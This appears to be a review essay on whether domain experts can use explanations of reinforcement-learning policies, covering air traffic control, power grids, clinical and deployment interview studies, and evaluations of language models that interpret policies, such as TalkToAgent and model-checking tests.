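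Each player predicted what would happen next in two situations. All eight were right with the graph of the current moment, and four were right with Shapley scores and the chance to look back at earlier moments. Zhang and colleagues rightly call this exploratory. If the two displays were equally helpful, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four players who did better with one display did better with the same one. The graph may also come close to giving players the answer, since it shows which units are likely to reduce the enemy's numbers.

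The players mostly gave the graphs more than 4 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust. One player was confused by two arrows showing that heavy units and ranged units each reduced the other. The experimenter had to explain that this was a trade-off in what to build, not a contradiction. Experts in a task don't automatically know how to read a new kind of diagram, though a control engineer might find such a loop easier after years of working with feedback.

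### Controllers of airspace and power grids

Two studies of air traffic control each provide only part of what is needed to test the claim. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) trains a deep policy but reports no test with controllers. The agent steers one aircraft across a square of airspace, turning left or right by five degrees or flying straight on, and must avoid a circular no-fly zone in the middle. Bars show how sensitive the highest Q-value is to each input.

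The bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest when the agent was near the zone, and Mehmeti and colleagues took this as a sign of the agent's "heightened awareness" of the danger. But the bars explain how good the agent expects its situation to be, rather than why it turned left. Also, in the set-up they describe, the zone is always in the same place, so the network never learned what a different position would mean. The heights of those two bars may therefore reveal little about how the agent avoids the zone. A controller who accepted the authors' reading would have understood the chart as intended but might still have learned something false.

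In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had real controllers think aloud while watching two agents manage simulated traffic. Neither agent used a learned policy. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculates the best plans for several aircraft together. The screen marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes. The researchers had chosen these displays after discussions with controllers.

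The displays let controllers find faults in the agents' decisions. They saw that Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a risk to the one ahead even though it was catching up by only 12 knots, a difference they considered "basically nothing". They couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Understanding the agents better gave the controllers reasons to trust them less, and their distrust grew when an agent repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that a transparent and safe agent may still not earn trust if it falls short of professional standards.

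Falcon's complete plans were harder to follow. One comment was that they were "a lot to interpret", with advantages and disadvantages compared with Hawk's simpler display. This is direct evidence from domain experts that an explanation can contain too much, but the findings are preliminary, and the researchers did not measure accuracy or reading time.

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) ran a competition designed around power grid operators' limited attention. An agent had to warn the operator in advance when it had little confidence in its proposed actions. Each alarm used up part of an attention budget, so an agent that raised too many would run out. The budget was an assumption about operators, and the competition didn't measure anyone's actual attention. But the design accounts for the attention that an explanation or warning takes up,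 which most methods for explaining policies ignore.

A later assistant, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), suggests several actions and shows a forecast of how each would affect the grid. The tank operator needs this kind of information about the recovery. The developers, who hoped to bring the technology "closer to the control room", tested the system in simulation, so their results don't show whether operators would use the forecasts.

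### Who sees explanations in deployed systems

The best-known study of how explanations are used in practice, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), predates most of this work. It is based on interviews with about 50 people in about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. The users were mostly machine learning engineers looking for faults in their own models before release.

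Domain experts were the next largest audience. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses in detail, of which five were for engineers and three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. All eight involve models that classify or predict, such as one that estimates whether someone will repay a loan, and none involves reinforcement learning.

The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to end users. Some explanations took too long to calculate or could leak private data. Others contradicted what domain experts believed, often because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in its data. Organisations therefore tended to treat the experts' judgement as correct and check explanations against it. This works well for catching a bad loan model, but it would be risky for the water tanks, because an engineer who expects Tank 1 to rise immediately could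 reject a correct explanation of the dip.

Newer studies suggest that developers are still the main users of explanations. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports interviews with 15 experts. Developers used explanations to check whether a model was plausible, but many interviewees doubted that explanations were a good way to build trust among end users. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), practitioners most wanted tools that explain a model after training, yet they seldom used them. The researchers suggest that existing tools may not suit practitioners' problems, or that practitioners may not know the tools exist.

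*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in machine learning generally. The 24 who used feature importance named 16 different techniques for it. Eighteen of the 34 had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because research supported it; they could give more than one reason. Fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

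This supports Kim and colleagues' suspicion that people pick methods without good guidance, but the respondents were specialists. A plant engineer would probably not choose better. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly, so the survey doesn't support a blanket claim that the tools are useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn, however, that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

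None of these four studies reports separately on reinforcement learning in the results described here. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* covers it, but only through interviews with frequent users. These studies therefore can't show how often plant operators or doctors leave reinforcement learning explanations unopened when they have access to them.

### Why the tools might go unused

The simplest reason is that few workplaces have a learned policy to explain. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, cites an earlier finding that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had tried it in a real one. The share of all buildings that use it must be far smaller. The obstacles listed in that finding are long training that needs a lot of data, weak security and robustness, and policies that don't carry over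 to other buildings, and they don't include problems with explanations.

The review does describe a deployment in which Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues used for the tanks, ran a building's cooling for two months. It controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. A result like that may persuade a building manager more than any chart of the policy's inputs would.

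Lack of evidence about outcomes matters most where an adviser exists but its value is unproven, as in the sepsis study. Some clinicians in that study still wanted a trial even though they had the explanations in front of them. A successful trial wouldn't necessarily make people read explanations more, because someone who trusts a system enough to leave it running unattended has little reason to look at its charts. One doctor imagined a system like this, which would agree with his own decisions 95% of the time and could run while he slept.

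The clinicians' complaints about doses and timing are also good evidence that explanations fit poorly with people's work. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of the 34 respondents had trouble integrating explanations into workflows. The evidence on time pressure is weaker, because the clinicians and gamers could take their time and the grid competition only assumed that attention was limited. It is still plausible that an operator facing an alarm won't study a graph.

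The idea that developers build explanation tools for themselves best fits the interviews on deployed systems, since developers are the ones who use these tools. It is also compatible with the idea that the output is hard to read. An organisation may keep explanations from its staff because staff would misread them, which leaves developers little reason to make the explanations more readable.

Some explanations are hard to read. The controllers watching Falcon had a lot to interpret, and the gamer needed help with the arrows. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that explanations based on important moments often require users to look through several images and work out the agent's strategy themselves. This effort could easily put off a busy engineer, but nobody in these cases stopped using a tool because its output was hard to read.

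On the available evidence, the shortage of deployed policies is most likely the main reason experts in industry struggle to use explanations, because it is enough to explain the problem on its own. A plant that already runs a policy could tell the other reasons apart by recording how often operators open the explanations, then replacing the charts on some shifts with a short forecast in the operators' own terms. If operators opened the forecast much more often, the old format was probably part of the problem. If they opened neither, the plant should ask whether they had time to look and whether knowing why the policy acted would have changed what they did.

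## Tests of language models as interpreters of a policy

A large language model could act as an interpreter for an operator who wants, for example, a forecast in plain terms. The operator types a question, the model picks an explanation method that could answer it, a program runs the method, and the model describes the result. The operator would no longer have to choose a method or read its charts. But the model can misread a chart and still describe it convincingly, so researchers need to test its answers as well as its choice of method.

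### Five roles for one language model

TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues' system for the four tanks, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in five roles, each with its own instructions. The coordinator reads the question, chooses an explanation function and fills in its settings, such as the time and the voltages. If no function fits, it returns an error. When a function needs extra code, the coder writes a short program to split the reward into parts or act as an alternative controller. The evaluator checks that the program does what the user asked, and the debugger suggests fixes. The explainer receives the finished charts, notes on how to read them and a description of the plant, and writes an answer of up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

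Code written by a language model often fails at first, so the system repeatedly tests the coder's program in the simulator. If the program crashes, the debugger reads the code and error message and writes advice, which the coder uses to revise the program. If it runs without crashing, the evaluator compares the resulting pump and level traces with the request, and a mismatch counts as another error. The system stops after about ten failed attempts.

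The published listing of this loop calls the evaluator only after a first attempt has crashed, so a program that ran the first time but did the wrong thing would pass unchecked. In the text, Kim and colleagues describe the check as applying generally, so the mistake may be only in the listing.

Users can ask about fixed voltages, a different style of control or a different controller, but only a different controller requires the coder to write a new policy. The coder's instructions limit it to simple if-then rules and require it to refuse requests for a PID controller. An operator therefore can't ask how the plant's old PID controller would have acted in comparison, though this may be the comparison they care about most.

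### A request for more conservative control

One of the published queries asks why the agent doesn't behave more conservatively between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. The coordinator recognises this as a question about style and calls the smoothing function with a factor $\alpha$ of 0.3. The smoothing formula can be rearranged as a weighted average:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t = 0.3\,a_t + 0.7\,a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}$$

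Each smoothed voltage is 30% of the agent's voltage and 70% of the previous smoothed voltage. If the agent jumps to a new voltage and holds it, $0.7^n$ of the gap remains after $n$ decisions, which is about half after two decisions (40 seconds) and about 3% after ten. The simulator runs the smoothed voltages, gives control back to the agent at 4,200 seconds and plots both runs. The explainer then describes the difference.

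In this query, the user supplied the value 0.3. If the user says only "conservative", the language model has to pick a number between 0 and 1, and its choice strongly affects the answer. With 0.9, the pump covers 90% of the distance in one decision, so the two runs would look almost the same. With 0.1, more than a third of the distance remains after the 200 seconds. An operator who doesn't see the number can't tell whether caution made little difference or the simulated policy was barely more cautious than the original.

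As written, the formula also smooths the voltages from the original run. During those 200 seconds the agent doesn't respond to the changed water levels, so the simulation shows a delayed copy of its original voltages. A cautious engineer would keep watching the tanks and correcting the voltages, and might do better.

### What Kim and colleagues tested

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 queries: 20 each on feature importance, expected outcomes, fixed voltages and style, and 10 on alternative controllers. They ran each test ten times. GPT-4.1 sent 97.5% of the queries to the right function when its instructions included a few worked examples, and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved style queries such as "keep the same action", which another function could also have handled. GPT-4.1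 also filled in the functions' settings correctly every time.

These are good results, but the researchers wrote the queries knowing which functions existed, and every query belonged to one of the five types. If an operator asks whether a dip is necessary, or whether the controller always behaves this way, no single function answers the question. The test doesn't show whether the coordinator would report this or pick the closest function.

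The researchers tested the code-writing loop on ten queries about alternative controllers. They repeated the whole set seven times, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and with and without the debugger. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same mistake, such as combining a list of four numbers with one of six. The evaluator caught subtler faults, such as a program that was supposed to run pump 1 at full power whenever Tank 1 was low but did so only some of the time.

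An attempt counted as a success if the program ran and the evaluator flagged no faults. The evaluator is also a language model, so the success rate depends on how many faults it detected. An exact check would be easy to add for reward decomposition, because the parts should always sum to the original reward.

Kim and colleagues judged the final explanations themselves and found them accurate and intuitive. They report no test with operators, engineers or anyone else. Two of the published answers suggest that independent readers would have been useful.

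In one query, the user asks about doing the opposite of what the agent did to limit the dip in Tank 1. The published answer advises against this because the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response, destabilizing both h1 and h2". However, the researchers report that in the simulation the dip in Tank 1 shrank and the one in Tank 2 grew. The advice is sound, but an operator who wanted to know whether the dip in Tank 1 could be reduced would get the wrong answer.

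Another answer attributes the on-off controller's poor performance to "aggressive switching" between 1 and 8 volts and doesn't mention that the rule paired each pump with the wrong tank. The explanation sounds plausible because switching may well have contributed, but someone who believed it might make the switching gentler and keep the wrong pairing.

### Requests that are vague or impossible

Choosing a function gets harder when people leave out information. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested this for an assistant that explains predictions of heart disease. The benchmark has 343 requests and a catalogue of 20 functions. Some requests refer back to earlier messages, lack a patient number, contradict the conversation or ask for something the assistant can't do. Another language model drafted many of them, and the researchers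 corrected them by hand.

The best of six models chose the right functions and settings, or correctly chose none, in 89.8% of cases, compared with 72.0% for the worst. On simple, direct requests, the best model was right in 94.9% of cases, which is closer to Kim and colleagues' result. When a request conflicted with the conversation, one model was right in 13 of 15 cases and another in 2 of 15. Barbu and colleagues used the weaker of these two in their study with people because its service was more stable.

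Some mistakes would be hard for a user to notice. When the user hadn't named a patient, two of the models sometimes explained the prediction for patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. Similarly, a control room operator might ask why pump 1 is slowing down and get a correct explanation of a different moment. The charts and text would agree, so nothing would look wrong unless the answer stated the time.

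### Checking answers against exact calculations

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether a language model understands the task it is describing, which none of the tests above shows. They used questions whose answers software can calculate exactly. A program called a model checker goes through every state of a small environment and calculates each action's highest possible chance of eventually reaching the goal. They then asked a language model the same question and compared the answers automatically.

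One of their example prompts describes a five-by-five grid with an exit at (4,4) and a trap at (2,3). The agent is at (1,3), and the model must rank the moves up, down, left and right from best to worst. In the calculation below, the coordinates are row and column, counted from zero at the top left, and the floor is slippery, as in another of their examples. A move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent slides to one side (10% each way). An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, and entering the trap ends the run.

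| Move from (1,3) | Chance of landing in the trap at once | Best chance of eventually reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0% | 100% |
| Left | 10% | 90% |
| Right | 10% | 90% |
| Down | 80% | 20% |

The best move is up, away from the exit. There is no time limit, so a detour does no harm, and from every other square the agent can reach the exit without risking the trap. Left and right tie, and the grader would accept either order. A model that reasoned by distance alone would probably put right or down first. The sample reply that Gross and Spieker print, only to show the format, ranks the moves right, down, up, left. This puts the step into the trap second, but the ranking looks reasonable to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

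They tested three open-weight models on seven environments, which included an icy grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a job schedule and a dam. Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before answering, scored 85% on average. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-size model, scored 70%, random guessing 51%, and the small Gemma 3 1B 43%. (The "1B" stands for a billion adjustable weights.)

The safer conclusion from the small model's score is that it did no better than guessing, not that it did worse. The researchers had chosen cases they expected to be hard, and on randomly chosen cases the model scored 55%, about the same as guessing. Some categories also seem to contain only one case, because random guessing scored exactly 0% or 100% on them. In an environment with seven categories, the answer to that one case changes the average by 14 percentage points.

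The scores also appear to include partial credit for close answers, although Gross and Spieker describe them as pass rates. When a question asked for a probability, random guessing scored between 45% and 75%, which couldn't happen if only exact answers counted.

The dam resembles the water tanks most closely. The agent must keep the reservoir within safe limits and meet demand while the inflow varies at random. On the hard cases, the scores were:

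| Question about the dam | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action is best? | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Which action is worst? | 85% | 25% | 30% |
| Which of two states is more promising? | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Which of two states is safer? | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Does this set contain a state with no way back to the goal? | 50% | 55% | 35% |

Both larger models nearly always identified the best action, but they did only about as well as chance on the last two questions. Their answers about safety were also near chance for randomly chosen states. A model could therefore correctly tell an operator that the agent's choice was the best available, then do no better than guessing at how dangerous the situation was. The operator would be more likely to believe the second statement because the first was correct.

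### Why a correct answer may still be a false explanation

Gross and Spieker argue that a model must pass their test to give faithful explanations. An explanation of a decision consists of smaller claims, such as that another action was worse or that a state was dangerous. A model that gets these claims wrong can't combine them into a correct explanation. This argument holds for a model that relies on its own reasoning, but it is less clear that it holds for a system like TalkToAgent, where a simulator calculates the consequences and the model only has to describe them.

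Passing these tests doesn't show that a language model can explain a learned policy, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour in an environment, and a learned policy may behave differently. Suppose a network moves up from square (1,3) of a grid because it moves up from every square in that column. A language model that understands the grid would say the agent is avoiding the trap. It would be right about the grid but not about why the network moved up, and a reader would wrongly expect the network to avoid other traps.

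The experiments also did not involve a learned policy or explanations. The models returned a ranking, a probability or a choice in a fixed format, so it is unknown what they would have written in sentences. Gross and Spieker say that their method could check claims about a particular policy in the same way, which would be a closer test. However, the method requires an exact model with a finite number of states, so an engineer would first have to divide the tank levels and voltages into steps.

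### What a model assumes when it doesn't know the policy

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* that a language model tends to assume an agent is acting sensibly. Their main test was a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. One version of the agents did this as soon as they found rubble or victims, while another explored every room first.

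In some situations both versions would make the same move, so the move alone didn't reveal the strategy. GPT-4 usually assumed that the agents were rescuing people. When they were exploring instead, it identified the strategy in none of 20 such cases, even with examples of the agent's past behaviour in its instructions. When given the rules behind the agent's choice, it identified the strategy in 18 of 20.

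The rules came from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. Small mistakes can lead the tree into situations that its training data doesn't cover, so the training method, DAgger, repeatedly lets the tree act, records what the agent would have done in the same situations, and retrains the tree. To explain a move, the software gives the language model the tree's path to that move. If rubble is visible but the path checks only for unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the agent is exploring.

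The same assumption could be dangerous for the tank operator. A language model could attribute any dip in Tank 1 to an inverse response, even if a badly trained network caused it. To test this, researchers could show a model both kinds of dip and see whether its explanations differ.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, who predicted an agent's next move before and after reading one. They read four kinds of explanation: the language model's account of the tree path, its account of the agent's past behaviour, the path written out with a template, and an explanation by a human expert. The language model's accounts of the path improved predictions significantly compared with no explanation, making the odds of being right about 4 times as high. Predictions made with these accounts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those made with the expert's explanations.

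The comparison with the template is the most relevant to the claim that experts can't make sense of raw output. Both versions came from the same path, but the odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with the language model's version. An increase of that size would raise 30% correct to about 89%. If the published ratios all come from one regression, as they appear to, people did worse after reading the template than before reading anything. This is strong evidence that wording matters, though the language model also had a description of the task and added its own inferences about the agent's intentions.

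People also seem to have made worse predictions with explanations based only on past behaviour than with no explanation, yet they rated these explanations about as helpful as those based on the path. In interviews, some participants said they liked an explanation even though it didn't match what the agent was doing, because it could have been true of another agent. As with the lay participants who were confident about saliency maps, people's approval was a poor guide to what they had learned from an explanation.

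The study found no evidence that people can reliably detect false statements in the explanations, but the researchers go further and conclude that people can't. The estimated odds of flagging an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained a false statement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 10. The participants were university students looking at an unfamiliar rescue task. A process engineer might spot a false statement about pumps more easily, unless it was the kind of statement that engineers expect to be true.

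The agents in the main tests followed rules the researchers had written, so that the true reasons for their actions were known. Zhang and colleagues also expect their method to work better for high-level explanations, such as which room a robot is heading for, than for explanations of a series of fine adjustments, which is what controlling pump voltages involves.

### Turning an explanation into a controller

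If an explanation states when the agent takes each action, researchers can test it by having a program follow it and observing the results. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested explanations this way for agents that balance a pole, land a spacecraft, drive a car up a hill and tilt mobile phone antennas.

A user asks, for example, when the agent will tilt an antenna up. A language model turns the question into a database query, which retrieves recorded situations in which the agent did so. The software converts each measurement to a level such as "low" or "medium", groups similar situations and lists the conditions they share. It then inserts these conditions into a text template. The researchers tried using three language models to write the text instead, but the models left out some information and misstated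 some.

To test the text, the software turns every condition back into a rule. If the same condition appears under several actions, the rule picks the action that the agent took most often. The researchers then count how often the rules match the agent's recorded actions, and let the rules control the system in the agent's place. The results for the antennas were:

| Controller | Matches the agent | Conditions in the explanation | Total reward |
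|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | | | 11.08 |
| Rules with two levels per measurement | 70.4% | 16.8 | 10.88 |
| Rules with six levels, tuned to match the agent | 80.2% | 20.0 | 10.10 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's 2017 method | 72.0% | 17.0 | 10.54 |

The rules that matched the agent best earned the least reward. Good performance therefore doesn't show that an explanation describes the agent, because different rules can succeed at the same task. A fairly good match doesn't guarantee good performance either. In the pole-balancing task, explanations matched about 73% of the agent's actions on average, but the rules scored only about 17% of the best result, since one wrong push can end the run.

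The match with recorded actions shows an operator how far to rely on the text as a description of the controller. Running the rules in a simulator shows whether they leave out something the task requires. Neither check measures whether people can understand the text, and a list of 20 conditions, each with several measurements, would be slow to read. Both checks also cover only what the agent does, not why, so they couldn't have caught the sentence that blamed the on-off controller's switching.

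### Whether people do better with a conversation

Direct evidence on conversation comes from neighbouring fields. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 lay participants planned a family's afternoon. Each of 19 goals, such as cooking dinner and taking the children to a match, was worth points, but many combinations were impossible. Participants had 15 minutes to find the plan with the most points.

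All participants could ask why a goal didn't fit or what they would have to give up for it, and exact planning software calculated the answers. The researchers had collected these types of question from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company, so the questions are at least a small record of what people in industry ask. One group chose questions from a menu and got templated answers. The other typed questions to a language model, or clicked on ones it suggested, and the model worded the answers.

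People who could converse rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier than the menu group did. But they averaged 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the menu group. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely for this task. The experiment had no group without explanations.

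People who asked more questions scored higher in the conversation group, but not in the menu group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation helps people who use it actively. But more capable or motivated people might have both asked more questions and planned better. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary how many questions people can ask.

Letting people type their own questions also removed less of the difficulty than one might expect. People in a pilot struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions, and 62% of the questions asked in the main experiment were suggested ones. Operators who don't know what they can ask about a policy may still need a menu, although it could list questions instead of methods.

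The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the software had interpreted 91 correctly. For most of the other nine, it asked for unnecessary clarification or answered from the conversation without running a new calculation. The researchers didn't measure whether the language model's final answers were correct.

Barbu and colleagues tested whether people did better with a conversational interface or a dashboard when both gave access to the same model and explanation methods. The model was a small decision tree that predicted heart disease, so it had no policy or future actions to explain. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers failed quality checks, and the remaining five are too few for firm conclusions.

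When asked which reading contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, four of the five participants answered correctly when using the conversational system. With the dashboard, all five instead named the reading that mattered most across all patients, even though the dashboard showed both kinds of importance side by side. This supports the view that domain experts have trouble finding the right output, and shows how a system that answers only the question asked can help.

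The conversation led one participant to name the language model, instead of the decision tree, when asked what kind of model made the predictions. An operator could similarly come to believe that the assistant on the screen controls the pumps, and judge the controller by how well the assistant writes. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a conversation and a dashboard together.

Barbu and colleagues also cite a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians, who accepted and trusted advice on ordering blood more when it came with a clinician-friendly explanation than with a raw chart of Shapley scores. The sample is much better, but acceptance and trust don't show whether the doctors understood the explanation or made better decisions.

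### How much the language model should write

Researchers can prevent some false statements by limiting what the language model does. In Barbu and colleagues' assistant, the model chooses which functions to run and describes what it is about to do, but it never receives the results, which the software displays using fixed templates. The model therefore can't misreport a result, and no patient data reaches the company that runs the model. But the model can't explain the result either, so the user has to interpret the chart alone.

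That restriction could make explanations less informative, since Zhang and colleagues' participants learned far more from a language model's wording than from a template. TalkToAgent instead lets the model interpret every chart, which risks producing misleading explanations. When the researchers' code for the importance scores was faulty, the model explained the faulty chart as readily as it later explained the corrected one.

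The two approaches can be combined, because some sentences are easy to check. If the explainer writes that Tank 1's level will fall for 60 seconds and recover by 4,300 seconds, a program can compare those numbers with the simulation before the operator sees them. A program can also show how the software interpreted the question, as Fouilhé and colleagues' interface does. For the request about conservative control, it could show that the simulation moved the pumps 30% of the way to the agent's voltages at each step. Sentences that give a reason, such as "because of the coupling between the tanks", are much harder to check and are the most likely to sound right whether or not the policy is good. The display could label these sentences as the language model's interpretation and show a simulation of the alternative beside them.
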